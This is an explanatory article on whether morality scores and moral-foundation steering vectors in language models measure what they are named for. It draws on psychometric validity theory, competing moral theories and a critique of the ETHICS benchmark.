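# Construct validity of morality measures used to steer and evaluate language models

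## What a morality direction is and what it would mean for it to be valid

Researchers study the moral tendencies of large language models by scoring their answers to questionnaires and benchmarks, and by recording the internal numbers a model computes while it processes moral texts and looking for a pattern that goes with a concept such as care or loyalty. Such a pattern is called a morality direction. Researchers can also add the pattern back into the model while it runs to change its output. This is called steering, and the added pattern is called a steering vector.

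Both lines of work name a number after a moral quality. Psychologists call such a quality a construct, meaning an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that they infer from responses. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting a score, or the effect of an intervention, in terms of the construct it is named after.

### A care vector and four ways to read it

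Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) report a typical result in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They computed a vector for the concept of care, added it to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and had the model rate the items of a moral questionnaire from 1 to 5. Adding the vector raised the care score by about 0.24 points per unit, and subtracting it lowered the score. The relationship was nearly linear. This kind of steering reduced the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the changes in the care score were probably not just a result of damage to the model.

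The obvious explanation is that the vector strengthens whatever in the model functions as concern for harm, but other explanations fit the same result. The vector might raise the model's ratings of all statements, in which case its loyalty and authority scores should rise too. It might give more weight to moral vocabulary, so that the model rates items with words like "suffer" higher but makes the same choices in practical cases. Or it might make the model's responses more positive in tone, which would lead the model to endorse kind-sounding statements.

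The scoring method makes the first of these rival explanations plausible. Yu and colleagues calculated the average rating from the probabilities the model gave to each digit from 1 to 5, rather than from a written answer, so even a slight shift towards "4" and "5" counts as more care. To detect such shifts, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing the distribution of answer labels before and after steering, confirming that accuracy holds up on tasks the model already did well, and measuring how closely the vector aligns with the output layer's directions for the labels themselves.

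Yu and colleagues say that steering along a care vector changes how "Care-coded" the responses are. A little later, after finding related shifts on a second questionnaire about values, they interpret their effects as "construct-level interventions on moral-cognitive representations". The second description claims much more than the first, and construct validity depends on whether the evidence supports the additional claim.

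### The theory and its instruments

Care is one of the five original foundations in Moral Foundations Theory, along with fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). The theory holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct foundations, though psychologists dispute whether morality is several things or one. It groups care and fairness as "individualizing" and the other three as "binding". The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-30) has six items for each foundation. For half of the items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral decisions, and for the other half they rate how much they agree with a statement. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) gives "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" as an example for care, and describes the usual scoring from 0 to 5. The 2023 revision, the MFQ-2, has 36 items and splits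 fairness into equality and proportionality. Yu and colleagues used the MFQ-2 and averaged those two into one fairness score. Whether either questionnaire measures the same thing in every culture is a separate question.

Each of the Moral Foundations Vignettes describes a violation in one sentence, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. Each belongs to one foundation or to a comparison category of broken social norms. Yu and colleagues built their vectors from these vignettes and from new ones that a language model wrote in the same style, about 200 for each category. The "care" texts therefore describe cruelty and don't have to show anyone being compassionate.

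### From texts to a vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector, which the next layer takes as input. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each of its activation vectors has 4,096 numbers. The activation at the last token can carry information from all the tokens before it, so researchers often use it to represent the whole text.

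To find a direction, they need a contrast set: a group A of texts that involve the concept and a group B that do not. The simplest recipe is the difference in means,

v = mean(A) − mean(B),

computed at one layer. Suppose that activations had only two numbers. Two care sentences give (5, 2) and (3, 4), with mean (4, 3), and two sentences about broken conventions give (2, −1) and (0, −1), with mean (1, −1). Then v = (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

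The other common method is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes w·h + b from an activation h. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the result is positive for texts in A and negative for texts in B, and the researcher uses w as the direction. The two methods usually give different vectors. The difference in means depends only on how far apart the groups' averages are on each coordinate, while a probe's weights also depend on how much the coordinate varies within each group. A probe can therefore give a large weight to a coordinate on which the groups differ only slightly but very consistently.

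Steering adds the direction to an activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

The size of α sets how far steering moves the activation along v, and its sign sets the direction. With h = (2, 1) and the unit vector above, α = 5 gives a new activation of (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5), and α = −5 gives (−1, −3). A researcher could also use the same vector for measurement, reporting the projection v·h as the amount of "care" in the activation. This projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 before steering and 7 after steering with α = 5. Yu and colleagues steered in both directions, by up to 20 per cent of the typical length of an activation at the layer.

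If the first coordinate tracked harm and the second an unpleasant tone, the vector v would move the activation by 3 on harm and by 4 on tone. Someone who knew only the vector's name would miss its larger effect, which is on tone. In a real model the coordinates have no labels, so nobody can see this by looking at them. The vector includes every average difference between the two groups of texts that shows up in the activations.

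The texts used to build a vector may also differ in ways unrelated to morality. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, built each of their vectors from a single pair of sentences, and they warn that any difference in sentiment within a pair would contaminate the result. Averaging over hundreds of vignettes removes the quirks of individual sentences but keeps any difference that is consistent across the set. Yu and colleagues checked two such differences, sentiment and length. Sentiment is similar in the two groups, with the care vignettes averaging −0.07 and the social-norm vignettes +0.01 on a standard score that runs from −1 to 1. Length differs more. The care vignettes average 14.1 words and the social-norm vignettes 11.9, with a standard deviation of 1.8 words in both, so a rule that used only length would sort the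 two groups well above chance. Calling the vector "care" doesn't rule out an effect of length, which would have to be tested.

### Where the method came from

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named this family of methods and introduced its usual division into representation reading, which finds a direction for a concept, and representation control, which uses that direction to change what the model does. In their basic reading procedure, they put each text into a template with a question about how much of the concept the text contains, record the activations, and fit a linear model to them. They applied it to concepts including honesty, morality, emotion and power-seeking. Their best-known result is an increase of 18.1 percentage points in accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark. They built on earlier work, including linear probes and ActAdd, a 2023 technique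 that takes the difference between the activations of individual prompts. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), still divides the field into reading and control.

In *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, Tlaie (2024) made an early attempt to steer a model between moral theories, using Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. The method uses two prompts, one stating that only moral duties matter, whatever the consequences, and the other stating the reverse. It adjusts the model's activations to be more like those from one prompt and less like those from the other. Two stronger language models then sorted the steered answers into eight schools of ethics, and the answers moved towards the intended school.

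In the example Tlaie gives, a parent has committed a crime. The model recommended reporting the parent whether it was unsteered, steered toward Kantian ethics or steered toward utilitarianism, and only its reasons changed. This could count as a success if we see an ethical theory as a way of justifying choices. But if we see it as a way of making choices, we need a dilemma in which the two theories recommend different acts, to check whether the model's recommendation changes with the steering. The result also fits the vocabulary explanation, since a model that talks about duty more often will get the Kantian label more often.

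### What construct validity requires

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe this kind of disagreement in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They imagine one person who uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. So whoever proposes a test has to say which behaviour the construct should produce and how it relates to other constructs. Cronbach and Meehl call these expected relations a nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and interpreting a test as a measure of that construct is justified when the network's predictions come true.

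Their example is a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing of a failed exam. Someone who reports only this correlation doesn't have to defend an interpretation of it. Someone who says that X measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations, such as that X measures academic aspiration. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, which supports anxiety, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which counts against aspiration. The evidence for the care vector is like the evidence for test X when only the first correlation is known.

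Cronbach and Meehl wanted the degree of validity stated as definitely as possible, rather than a verdict of "valid", and showed how one might bound it. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity is 0.60² = 36 per cent. That share would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) summarizes the modern view, in which validity is a property of an interpretation of scores and not of the instrument alone. An MFQ-2 care score, for example, could be good evidence about which moral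 statements a model endorses but poor evidence about how it treats people.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a test score reflects both the trait being measured and the method of measuring it. A general tendency to agree is a standard example of a method effect. To separate trait from method, a researcher has to measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 in which schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty were each measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Rated courtesy correlated 0.74 with rated honesty but only 0.13 with courtesy on the association test, and the two measures of honesty correlated only 0.12. The method accounted for far more of the agreement than the trait did. Psychologists still use this logic.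 *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* applies it to correlations between latent variables, which a statistical model estimates from several indicators each.

From this tradition come five kinds of evidence that bear on a moral measure.

- Content evidence shows that the items cover the construct. A care scale that asked only about physical injury would leave out humiliation.
- Structural evidence shows that the items and subscales relate to one another as the theory predicts. Among 1,282 Norwegians who took the MFQ-30, care correlated 0.61 with fairness and only 0.18 with authority, as Andersen and Dichas report, which fits the division into individualizing and binding foundations.
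- Convergent evidence shows that different methods agree about the same construct. Models that score high on care in a questionnaire should also judge vignettes about cruelty more harshly.
- Discriminant evidence shows that a measure can be told apart from measures of neighbouring constructs. A care score that rose and fell with the purity score across all models would be hard to defend as a measure of care.
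- Predictive evidence shows that the score forecasts something outside the test. A model with a high care score should more often object when a user's plan would hurt a third person.

Many benchmarks for language models present no evidence of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found such evidence in 53.4 per cent of them. It also found that 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested.

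### A valid score and a valid intervention

A vector that changes a model's score on a good questionnaire has not necessarily changed the construct the questionnaire measures, just as a match held under an accurate thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. A vector could also increase a model's concern for harm while the model answers "3" to every item, so that the score doesn't reflect the change.

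*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) puts the distinction in causal terms. A researcher who cannot apply a treatment a applies a proxy a′ instead. The proxy is valid for an outcome y if it has the same effect as the treatment, τ(a, y) = τ(a′, y), with the recipe behind the model held fixed. A researcher who cannot observe y records a proxy outcome y′, and must justify that substitution separately. In the care experiment, a is an increase in concern for harm, a′ is adding the vector, y might be how the model treats people it could hurt, and y′ is the questionnaire score. The experiment measures the effect of a′ on y′, but most readers are interested in the effect of a on y.

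Cronbach and Meehl discuss a close parallel, the coaching of pupils for mental tests. If coaching improves both the test score and the pupil's intellectual work in school, the higher score is evidence for the test's validity, but if it improves only test-taking, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Steering resembles coaching, except that the validity of the steering vector is also in doubt. When a vector changes only the questionnaire score, the vector may not capture the construct, or the questionnaire may measure something else, and that experiment alone cannot show which.

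Evidence from inside the model has similar limits. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) points out that a probe that can read a property from activations does not show that the model uses that property, and that an intervention that changes behaviour does not by itself identify the concept responsible. One established remedy is to require that an intervention on one attribute leave the others unchanged. This is too strict for moral foundations, because the theory predicts that related foundations will move together. Researchers can still test whether the foundations move in roughly the pattern the theory predicts.

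Andersen and Dichas report the data needed for such a test. They steered Gemma 4-E4B-it, a small open model from Google, with a vector pointing from betrayal to loyalty, and recorded all five scores on the Norwegian MFQ-30, each of which can range from 6 to 36.

| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
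| Towards loyalty (α = +5) | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Towards betrayal (α = −5) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

Steering towards loyalty raised the loyalty score by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. Some of that would be expected. Loyalty and authority correlate 0.67 in the Norwegian sample, and a person 5.7 points higher on loyalty would on average be about 3.7 points higher on authority. The observed rise in authority was more than twice that, though the comparison is rough because differences between people need not match the effects of an intervention on one model. Care and fairness fell by nearly 8 points each, although in people both go up slightly with loyalty. Those falls also count against the explanation that steering simply made the model agree with everything. Steering towards betrayal should have lowered loyalty, but it raised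 it by 1.0.

Steering in either direction brought the five scores closer together, which suggests that the vector blurred the model's distinctions between the foundations more than it moved the model along an axis of loyalty. The vector came from one pair of sentences, at a layer fixed in advance and a dose tuned on a different model, so a better vector might separate the foundations more clearly. Yu and colleagues used far more text and searched for the best layer. However, their dose–response curves plot each vector only against the subscale that shares its name, and the loyalty vector in the table would also have shown a gain on such a plot.

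## Deciding which construct the word morality names

Researchers can check whether a vector captures loyalty only after its maker defines loyalty, and research on language and morality often leaves such terms undefined. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in natural language processing and found that 61 did not define the moral terms they used. Fifty-nine papers drew on moral psychology, which studies how people make moral judgments, and 49 of those used Moral Foundations Theory. Only 26 mentioned an ethical theory (an account of which acts are right and why), and only 16 went into any detail. Ten papers mentioned both moral psychology and ethical theory, and 17 mentioned neither. Some used "morality" as a synonym for "value" or "moral foundation".

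The confusion affects what counts as evidence. Vida and colleagues list 11 papers that present their work as applied or descriptive ethics but whose models produce moral judgments on new cases. One of these papers introduced Delphi, a 2021 system that returns verdicts on everyday acts. Its makers wanted to model how people judge, and critics objected that it was telling users what is right. If Delphi predicts popular opinion well, that is evidence that it describes people's judgments accurately, but showing that it gives good advice would take a separate argument because popular opinion can be wrong.

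### Five constructs that share the name

Suppose a user asks a model to help him write to his mother, who has early dementia. He wants the message to say her move to a care home will last two weeks, although the family has decided it will be permanent. Researchers could measure at least five different things in this case and call each of them morality.

They could measure the model's moral concerns, meaning how much weight it gives to the mother's distress, to honesty or to a son's duty. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures such concerns. A respondent with a high care score gives suffering a lot of weight but is not necessarily morally good. Validating such a score requires convergent and discriminant evidence.

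They could also record whether the model calls the lie wrong and compare its verdict with an answer key, as the ETHICS benchmark does. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on this kind of match with human judgments. A high score means agreement with the people behind the key, so a researcher has to report who they were and how much they agreed with each other. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that the models matched human judgments where people largely agreed but failed to capture the spread of opinion where people were divided. A benchmark that drops contested cases will therefore tend to overstate how well a model matches human judgment. Verdicts also need to stay the same when the format changes trivially. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that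 very small changes to the labels of the answer options changed the conclusions about which lives a model would spare in driving dilemmas.

Adherence to a normative theory is another possible target. An act utilitarian would approve the lie if it led to the least suffering overall, while a strict Kantian would forbid it. A high utilitarian score should mean that the model recommends what utilitarianism requires when rival theories require something else. Chiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 examples for *MoReBench* to test reasoning under five ethical frameworks, and found that models favoured some of them, such as Bentham's act utilitarianism and Kantian deontology. This shows which theories models handle better or prefer, but someone who rejects both theories would not regard favouring them as a moral achievement.

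A measure of competence in moral reasoning would test whether the model notices what matters in the case, such as how much the mother can still understand and whether she has asked to be told the truth. A high score means that the model's answers depend on such facts and not on irrelevant ones. Showing this requires changing the facts one at a time and checking whether the answers change.

Finally, the word can name moral conduct, such as whether the model writes the message and whether it gives way when the son insists. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of model abilities, separates moral judgment from moral motivation and moral implementation. It defines motivation as consistency between stated principles and actual outputs, and implementation as carrying out a decision despite risk or opposition. A high conduct score requires observed behaviour under pressure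 and some standard for good behaviour besides consistency, because a model could be consistently callous.

### Apt answers and apt reasons

Moral competence has received the most careful treatment. In 2026, Haas and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for evaluating it. Their central distinction, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that has memorized the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them can perform well without being competent.

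The roadmap identifies three obstacles to measuring competence. One is the facsimile problem, which is that good answers may only imitate moral reasoning. Haas and colleagues therefore propose testing models on cases they are unlikely to have seen, built so that the familiar answer is wrong. In one such case, artificial insemination makes a father his child's half-brother. They also want evaluators to repeat each case in different wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

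The second obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral question at once. Deceiving a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually acceptable when planning a surprise party. Whether the deception happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Evaluators can vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that the model's answer changes only in response to the relevant ones.

The third obstacle is pluralism, which accounts of the roadmap describe differently. The UAB account describes moral standards as varying between cultures and domains, so tests of competence may need to be culturally specific. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different problem: a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of its own. Culturally specific tests would help with the first problem, but the second requires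 checking whether the model keeps to one perspective without being told which to adopt.

Joshua May, the co-author interviewed in the UAB account, doubts that current systems are morally competent. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, argues that they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human and invites doubters to try the best models on any moral problem they like. Good answers to newly invented problems are some evidence of this ability, since a model cannot have memorized them all. But people rarely change one detail at a time in a conversation, so the answers are weak evidence about which considerations produced them. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick out the morally relevant features of a case among distracting details, and several did worse than people. Models have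 improved a great deal since, so the test's design is now more useful than its ranking.

Competence tests also have a problem with answer keys, because somebody must decide which features are morally relevant. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects that both the roadmap and the test by Kilov and colleagues rely on a human standard, and proposes measuring structural conditions of competence instead. This avoids taking sides between moral outlooks, but a model that reliably treated cruelty as a reason for an act might meet many structural conditions. Ruling that model out requires some moral content in the definition of competence.

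The term "moral competence" is also unsettled. Kilov and colleagues define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which is close to conduct. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* uses a test based on Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, in which the respondent considers statements about two dilemmas. These definitions describe different constructs, and there is no reason to expect scores on them to agree.

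### One moral concern or several

A researcher who chooses to measure moral concerns must also decide how many there are. Moral Foundations Theory traces each foundation to a different problem that human ancestors faced. According to the summary in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024), care arose from protecting children, loyalty from forming coalitions and sanctity from avoiding disease. The best argument for several foundations is that people condemn some acts in which they see no victim. Jonathan Haidt, one of the theory's founders, tested this with stories such as one about a family that eats its dog after a car kills it.

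Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that perceived harm underlies all moral judgment. They define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient, as the observer sees it. The patient can be a child, a soul or the social order, so people who agree that harm is wrong can still disagree about chastity. In one experiment, people under time pressure read made-up verbs such as "gish". They condemned a man more when he "gished" someone intentionally and when the victim cried.

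Schein and Gray also point to large overlaps between the supposed foundations. In data published by the makers of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, authority correlated 0.88 with loyalty and 0.80 with purity. Schein and Gray conclude that the foundations, like musical genres, are useful for sorting moral content but are not separate mechanisms.

The "gish" experiment shows that harm can produce condemnation, which proponents of Moral Foundations Theory accept. The dispute is over whether people ever condemn an act without perceiving harm. The correlations do not settle this, since distinct things can correlate strongly, as arm length and leg length do. The flexibility of perceived harm also makes dyadic morality hard to refute. According to Schein and Gray, judging an act immoral makes it seem more harmful, so a person who reports harm may have perceived it before condemning the act or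 only afterwards.

The theory of morality as cooperation instead defines morality as a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. It includes seven: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting possession. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for these behaviours in records of 60 societies, and report in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* that the societies always valued them positively and that most of the behaviours appeared in most cultures. This is good evidence that people everywhere moralize cooperation. It does not show that they moralize nothing else, because the researchers looked only for cooperative behaviours.

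The theories predict different correlations between questionnaire items. Under Moral Foundations Theory, an answer reflects one foundation plus noise. If each item correlates 0.7 with its foundation, two items from the same foundation should correlate 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If two foundations correlate 0.3 with each other, an item from one should correlate 0.49 × 0.3 ≈ 0.15 with an item from the other.

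Dyadic morality allows such clusters too, because someone who thinks impurity damages the soul will condemn many impure acts. Its distinctive prediction is that little should hold a cluster together once we account for perceived harm. Suppose that two purity items correlate 0.49, and that each correlates 0.7 with a person's tendency to see harm in impure acts. The partial correlation, which is what remains between the items after removing what harm predicts, is

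(0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.

If each item correlated only 0.4 with perceived harm, the partial correlation between the items would be (0.49 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.39, and something besides harm would connect them. Schein and Gray allow a role for norms and negative feeling, so a small partial correlation would be consistent with their theory.

Morality as cooperation predicts different clusters. Moral Foundations Theory places both feeding one's own child and comforting a stranger under care, but morality as cooperation places only the first under kinship. It also predicts that returning a favour and dividing a cake equally will fall into separate clusters, and that purity will not have its own. Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, report support for seven factors but not for the five of the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire. However,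 *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* notes that only the relevance half of Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa's questionnaire fitted the data well.

These theories are about human moral judgment, so they predict directions in a language model only if we assume that the model's activations are organized in a similar way. Under that assumption, Moral Foundations Theory predicts a separable direction for each foundation, dyadic morality predicts a large shared component that tracks perceived harm, and morality as cooperation predicts seven directions, with kinship separate from kindness to strangers.

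Two of these predictions can come true together. Suppose that the care vector is (4, 1, 0) and the purity vector is (4, 0, 1), both measured against neutral texts, and that the first coordinate tracks perceived harm. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 16/17 ≈ 0.94. Supporters of dyadic morality could cite the large shared component, while supporters of Moral Foundations Theory could cite a probe's ability to separate the two groups of texts using only the other coordinates. A better test would remove the harm coordinate while the model judges impure acts. If the model stopped condemning them, its condemnation depended on harm; otherwise, it had some other basis.

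Even that result would not settle the dispute about people. A model is trained to predict text, and stories about treason contain soldiers, flags and enemies that stories about cruelty to a classmate do not. The model's activations for the two kinds of story would probably be separable even if every author condemned both acts because of the harm they do. Training data probably also includes a good deal of writing about Moral Foundations Theory, and models may reproduce its categories for that reason. Researchers who write their texts to fit five categories are also likely to find five directions, and might find seven if they wrote texts for seven categories.

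### Moral rules, conventions and comparison texts

A direction also depends on what the moral texts are compared with. Many researchers compare them with violations of social convention, a contrast that goes back to the psychologist Elliot Turiel. *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Turiel's test. A child hears about a transgression and says whether it is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, whether it would be wrong in another place or time, and why. Typical children say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only while there is a rule against it. Most children respond differently to the two kinds of act by the age of four.

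Critics dispute whether this pattern identifies moral judgment. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar treated a widow's eating fish as a moral wrong, while Americans in Chicago saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and colleagues replied that the Indian participants saw the act as harmful, because they believed fish would arouse the widow's desire and so make her husband's spirit suffer. In more recent studies, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked participants directly whether anyone was harmed, and many acts that participants called harmless still produced the moral pattern. That counts against Turiel's view that moral rules concern harm, justice and rights, and it also poses a problem for dyadic morality. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the cross-cultural question as open, because many of the older studies used flawed methods.

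Disgust also complicates the distinction between moral and conventional violations. Shaun Nichols found that people judged spitting in one's own water glass at dinner much as they judged moral violations, even if the host allowed it. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the study, 71 per cent of participants thought that the act negatively affected the other guests, so perceived harm might explain the result instead, but under either explanation the act is a poor example of a purely conventional violation.

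The most practical objection for anyone building a vector is that the distinction between moral and conventional transgressions may partly be a difference in degree of seriousness. When Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker matched the two kinds of transgression on how serious they seemed, children stopped distinguishing them in the usual way. This finding comes from a 2002 conference paper and needs replication.

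A vector's content depends on which text is subtracted from the care violation. Suppose that the components of an activation add up, where n is the violation of a norm, s is one unit of seriousness and c is whatever is specific to care. A care violation might then be n + 4s + c, a broken convention n + s and a neutral text 0. Subtracting the neutral text gives n + 4s + c, so the vector includes norm-breaking in general. Subtracting the broken convention gives 3s + c, which removes norm-breaking but keeps most of the seriousness. Only subtracting a broken convention that people find equally serious, n + 4s, leaves just c.

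Subtracting equally serious loyalty violations also removes n and s, but what remains depends on the structural dispute. If perceived harm is part of both kinds of violation, the subtraction removes some of the harm that a care vector should contain and leaves mostly differences in subject matter. A researcher can therefore subtract broken conventions to isolate what moral violations share, or violations of other foundations to isolate what is specific to one foundation. In both cases, people from the population of interest should rate each text for harm and seriousness and answer Turiel's questions about it, so that the researcher can drop "conventions" that the raters treat as moral.

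### A specification for concern for harm

For a measure of moral concern to be used with a steering vector, concern for harm is defined as how much less a model's judgments and advice favor an option as that option causes someone more suffering, with everything else in the case held fixed.

The definition of concern for harm excludes caring vocabulary, a warm tone and a general readiness to call things wrong. It excludes knowledge of what hurts people, since a model could have that knowledge and give it no weight. It also excludes conduct, so a high score would not show how the model behaves when it can act for itself. The most similar constructs are severity, fairness and warmth towards the user, and each of the three predictions below distinguishes concern for harm from one of them.

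The prediction about severity uses pairs of cases that differ only in whether somebody suffers. Suppose the unsteered model rates the harmful version 4.2 for wrongness and the harmless version 2.0, a gap of 2.2. Steering towards concern for harm should widen the gap, for example to 2.7, with ratings of 4.8 and 2.1. If the ratings become 4.8 and 2.6, the gap is still 2.2 and the vector has only made the model rate both versions more severely.

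Testing whether steering increases the weight a model gives to suffering over fairness requires cases in which the two conflict. For example, a clinic has one dose of painkiller left and must give it either to the next person in the queue or to the patient in most pain. Steering should make the model choose the patient in most pain more often. Because the model has to choose, rating everything higher cannot produce this result. If its choices stay the same, the vector has not increased the weight of suffering against fairness, even if the questionnaire score changes.

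To separate concern from warmth, the test prompt should come from a user who likes a plan that would hurt somebody else and who describes it without moral vocabulary. He might mention that he is going away for the weekend and that his elderly father, who cannot cook, will manage until Monday. If the vector increases concern, the steered model should point out the problem more often than the unsteered one, even though the user would rather not hear it. If it objects less often and wishes him a pleasant trip, the vector has probably increased warmth towards the user instead.

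## Checking what a moral benchmark's items and labels test

A careful definition, such as the one for concern for harm, is of little use if a test's items measure something else, and checking this requires reading the items. ETHICS is a useful benchmark to practise on because researchers both score models on it and train probes on its labelled texts. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced this set of more than 130,000 examples to assess how well language models know basic moral concepts.

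### The five parts of ETHICS

| Part | What the model decides | Example | Agreement needed to keep an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a claim about fair treatment or desert is reasonable | A seller thinks he deserves a customer's good publicity because he sold him a nice truck | 4 of 5 workers |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse, or a duty that supposedly comes with a role, is reasonable | Asked to walk a dog, someone replies that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago | 4 of 5 workers |
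| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits what someone did | Eric holds the elevator for a running man: is he polite, rude, mad, shy or fearful? | 3 of 3 workers |
| Utilitarianism | Which situation is more pleasant for the person in it | Biting into a sour apple, or into a capsule of laundry detergent | A majority of 7 workers |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong | "I broke into a building" | 4 of 5 workers, or 95 per cent of votes on Reddit |

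Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote most of the items, and other workers relabelled them. For the longer commonsense items, Hendrycks and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes. They deliberately left out moral dilemmas and assumed ordinary circumstances throughout, so breaking into a building counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

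A label in ETHICS records what English-speaking people in the United States, Canada and Britain agree on in easy cases. When workers in India relabelled the short commonsense test items, their majority answer matched the original label 93.9 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than different values.

Scores on the five parts are not comparable. In justice and deontology, a model gets credit only if it answers every item in a group of related items correctly, so guessing on a group of four yes-or-no items succeeds about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). A score of 60 per cent would therefore be impressive on justice but poor on commonsense morality, where guessing gets 50 per cent.

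### Pleasantness is not utilitarianism

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, argue that the ETHICS benchmark's items on utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics do not test those theories. Utilitarianism evaluates acts by the well-being of everyone they affect, whereas the benchmark's utilitarianism items test judgements of how pleasant a situation is for one person. Suppose that a man wants to play loud music at night, which would raise his well-being by 5 units and lower that of each of four neighbours by 2. The total change is 5 − 8 = −3, so a utilitarian would tell him not to. The evening would still be more pleasant for him with the music, so the benchmark's criterion would favour playing it.

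Only some utilitarians equate well-being with pleasure. Others measure it by, for example, how far people get what they prefer. People who reject utilitarianism also know that a sour apple is nicer than detergent, so knowing this isn't evidence that someone is a utilitarian.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on the pleasantness comparisons and had it assign a utility to new sentences. It rated seeing lots of starving people (−7.8) as less bad than seeing one starving child (−10.9). None of the training comparisons had required it to add up suffering across people. A probe trained on the same comparisons would also learn pleasantness, even if it were called something else.

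The deontology items have a similar problem. They ask, for example, whether a high-school teacher should give students feedback or let them cheat. A deontologist and a rule utilitarian, who supports whichever rules have the best consequences, give the same answer. The theories differ about why a rule binds us. An item could tell them apart by describing a promise-keeping rule that no longer benefits anyone and asking whether the promise still binds. Likewise, someone can recognize that Eric was polite without accepting virtue ethics, the view that virtues are more basic than duties or consequences.

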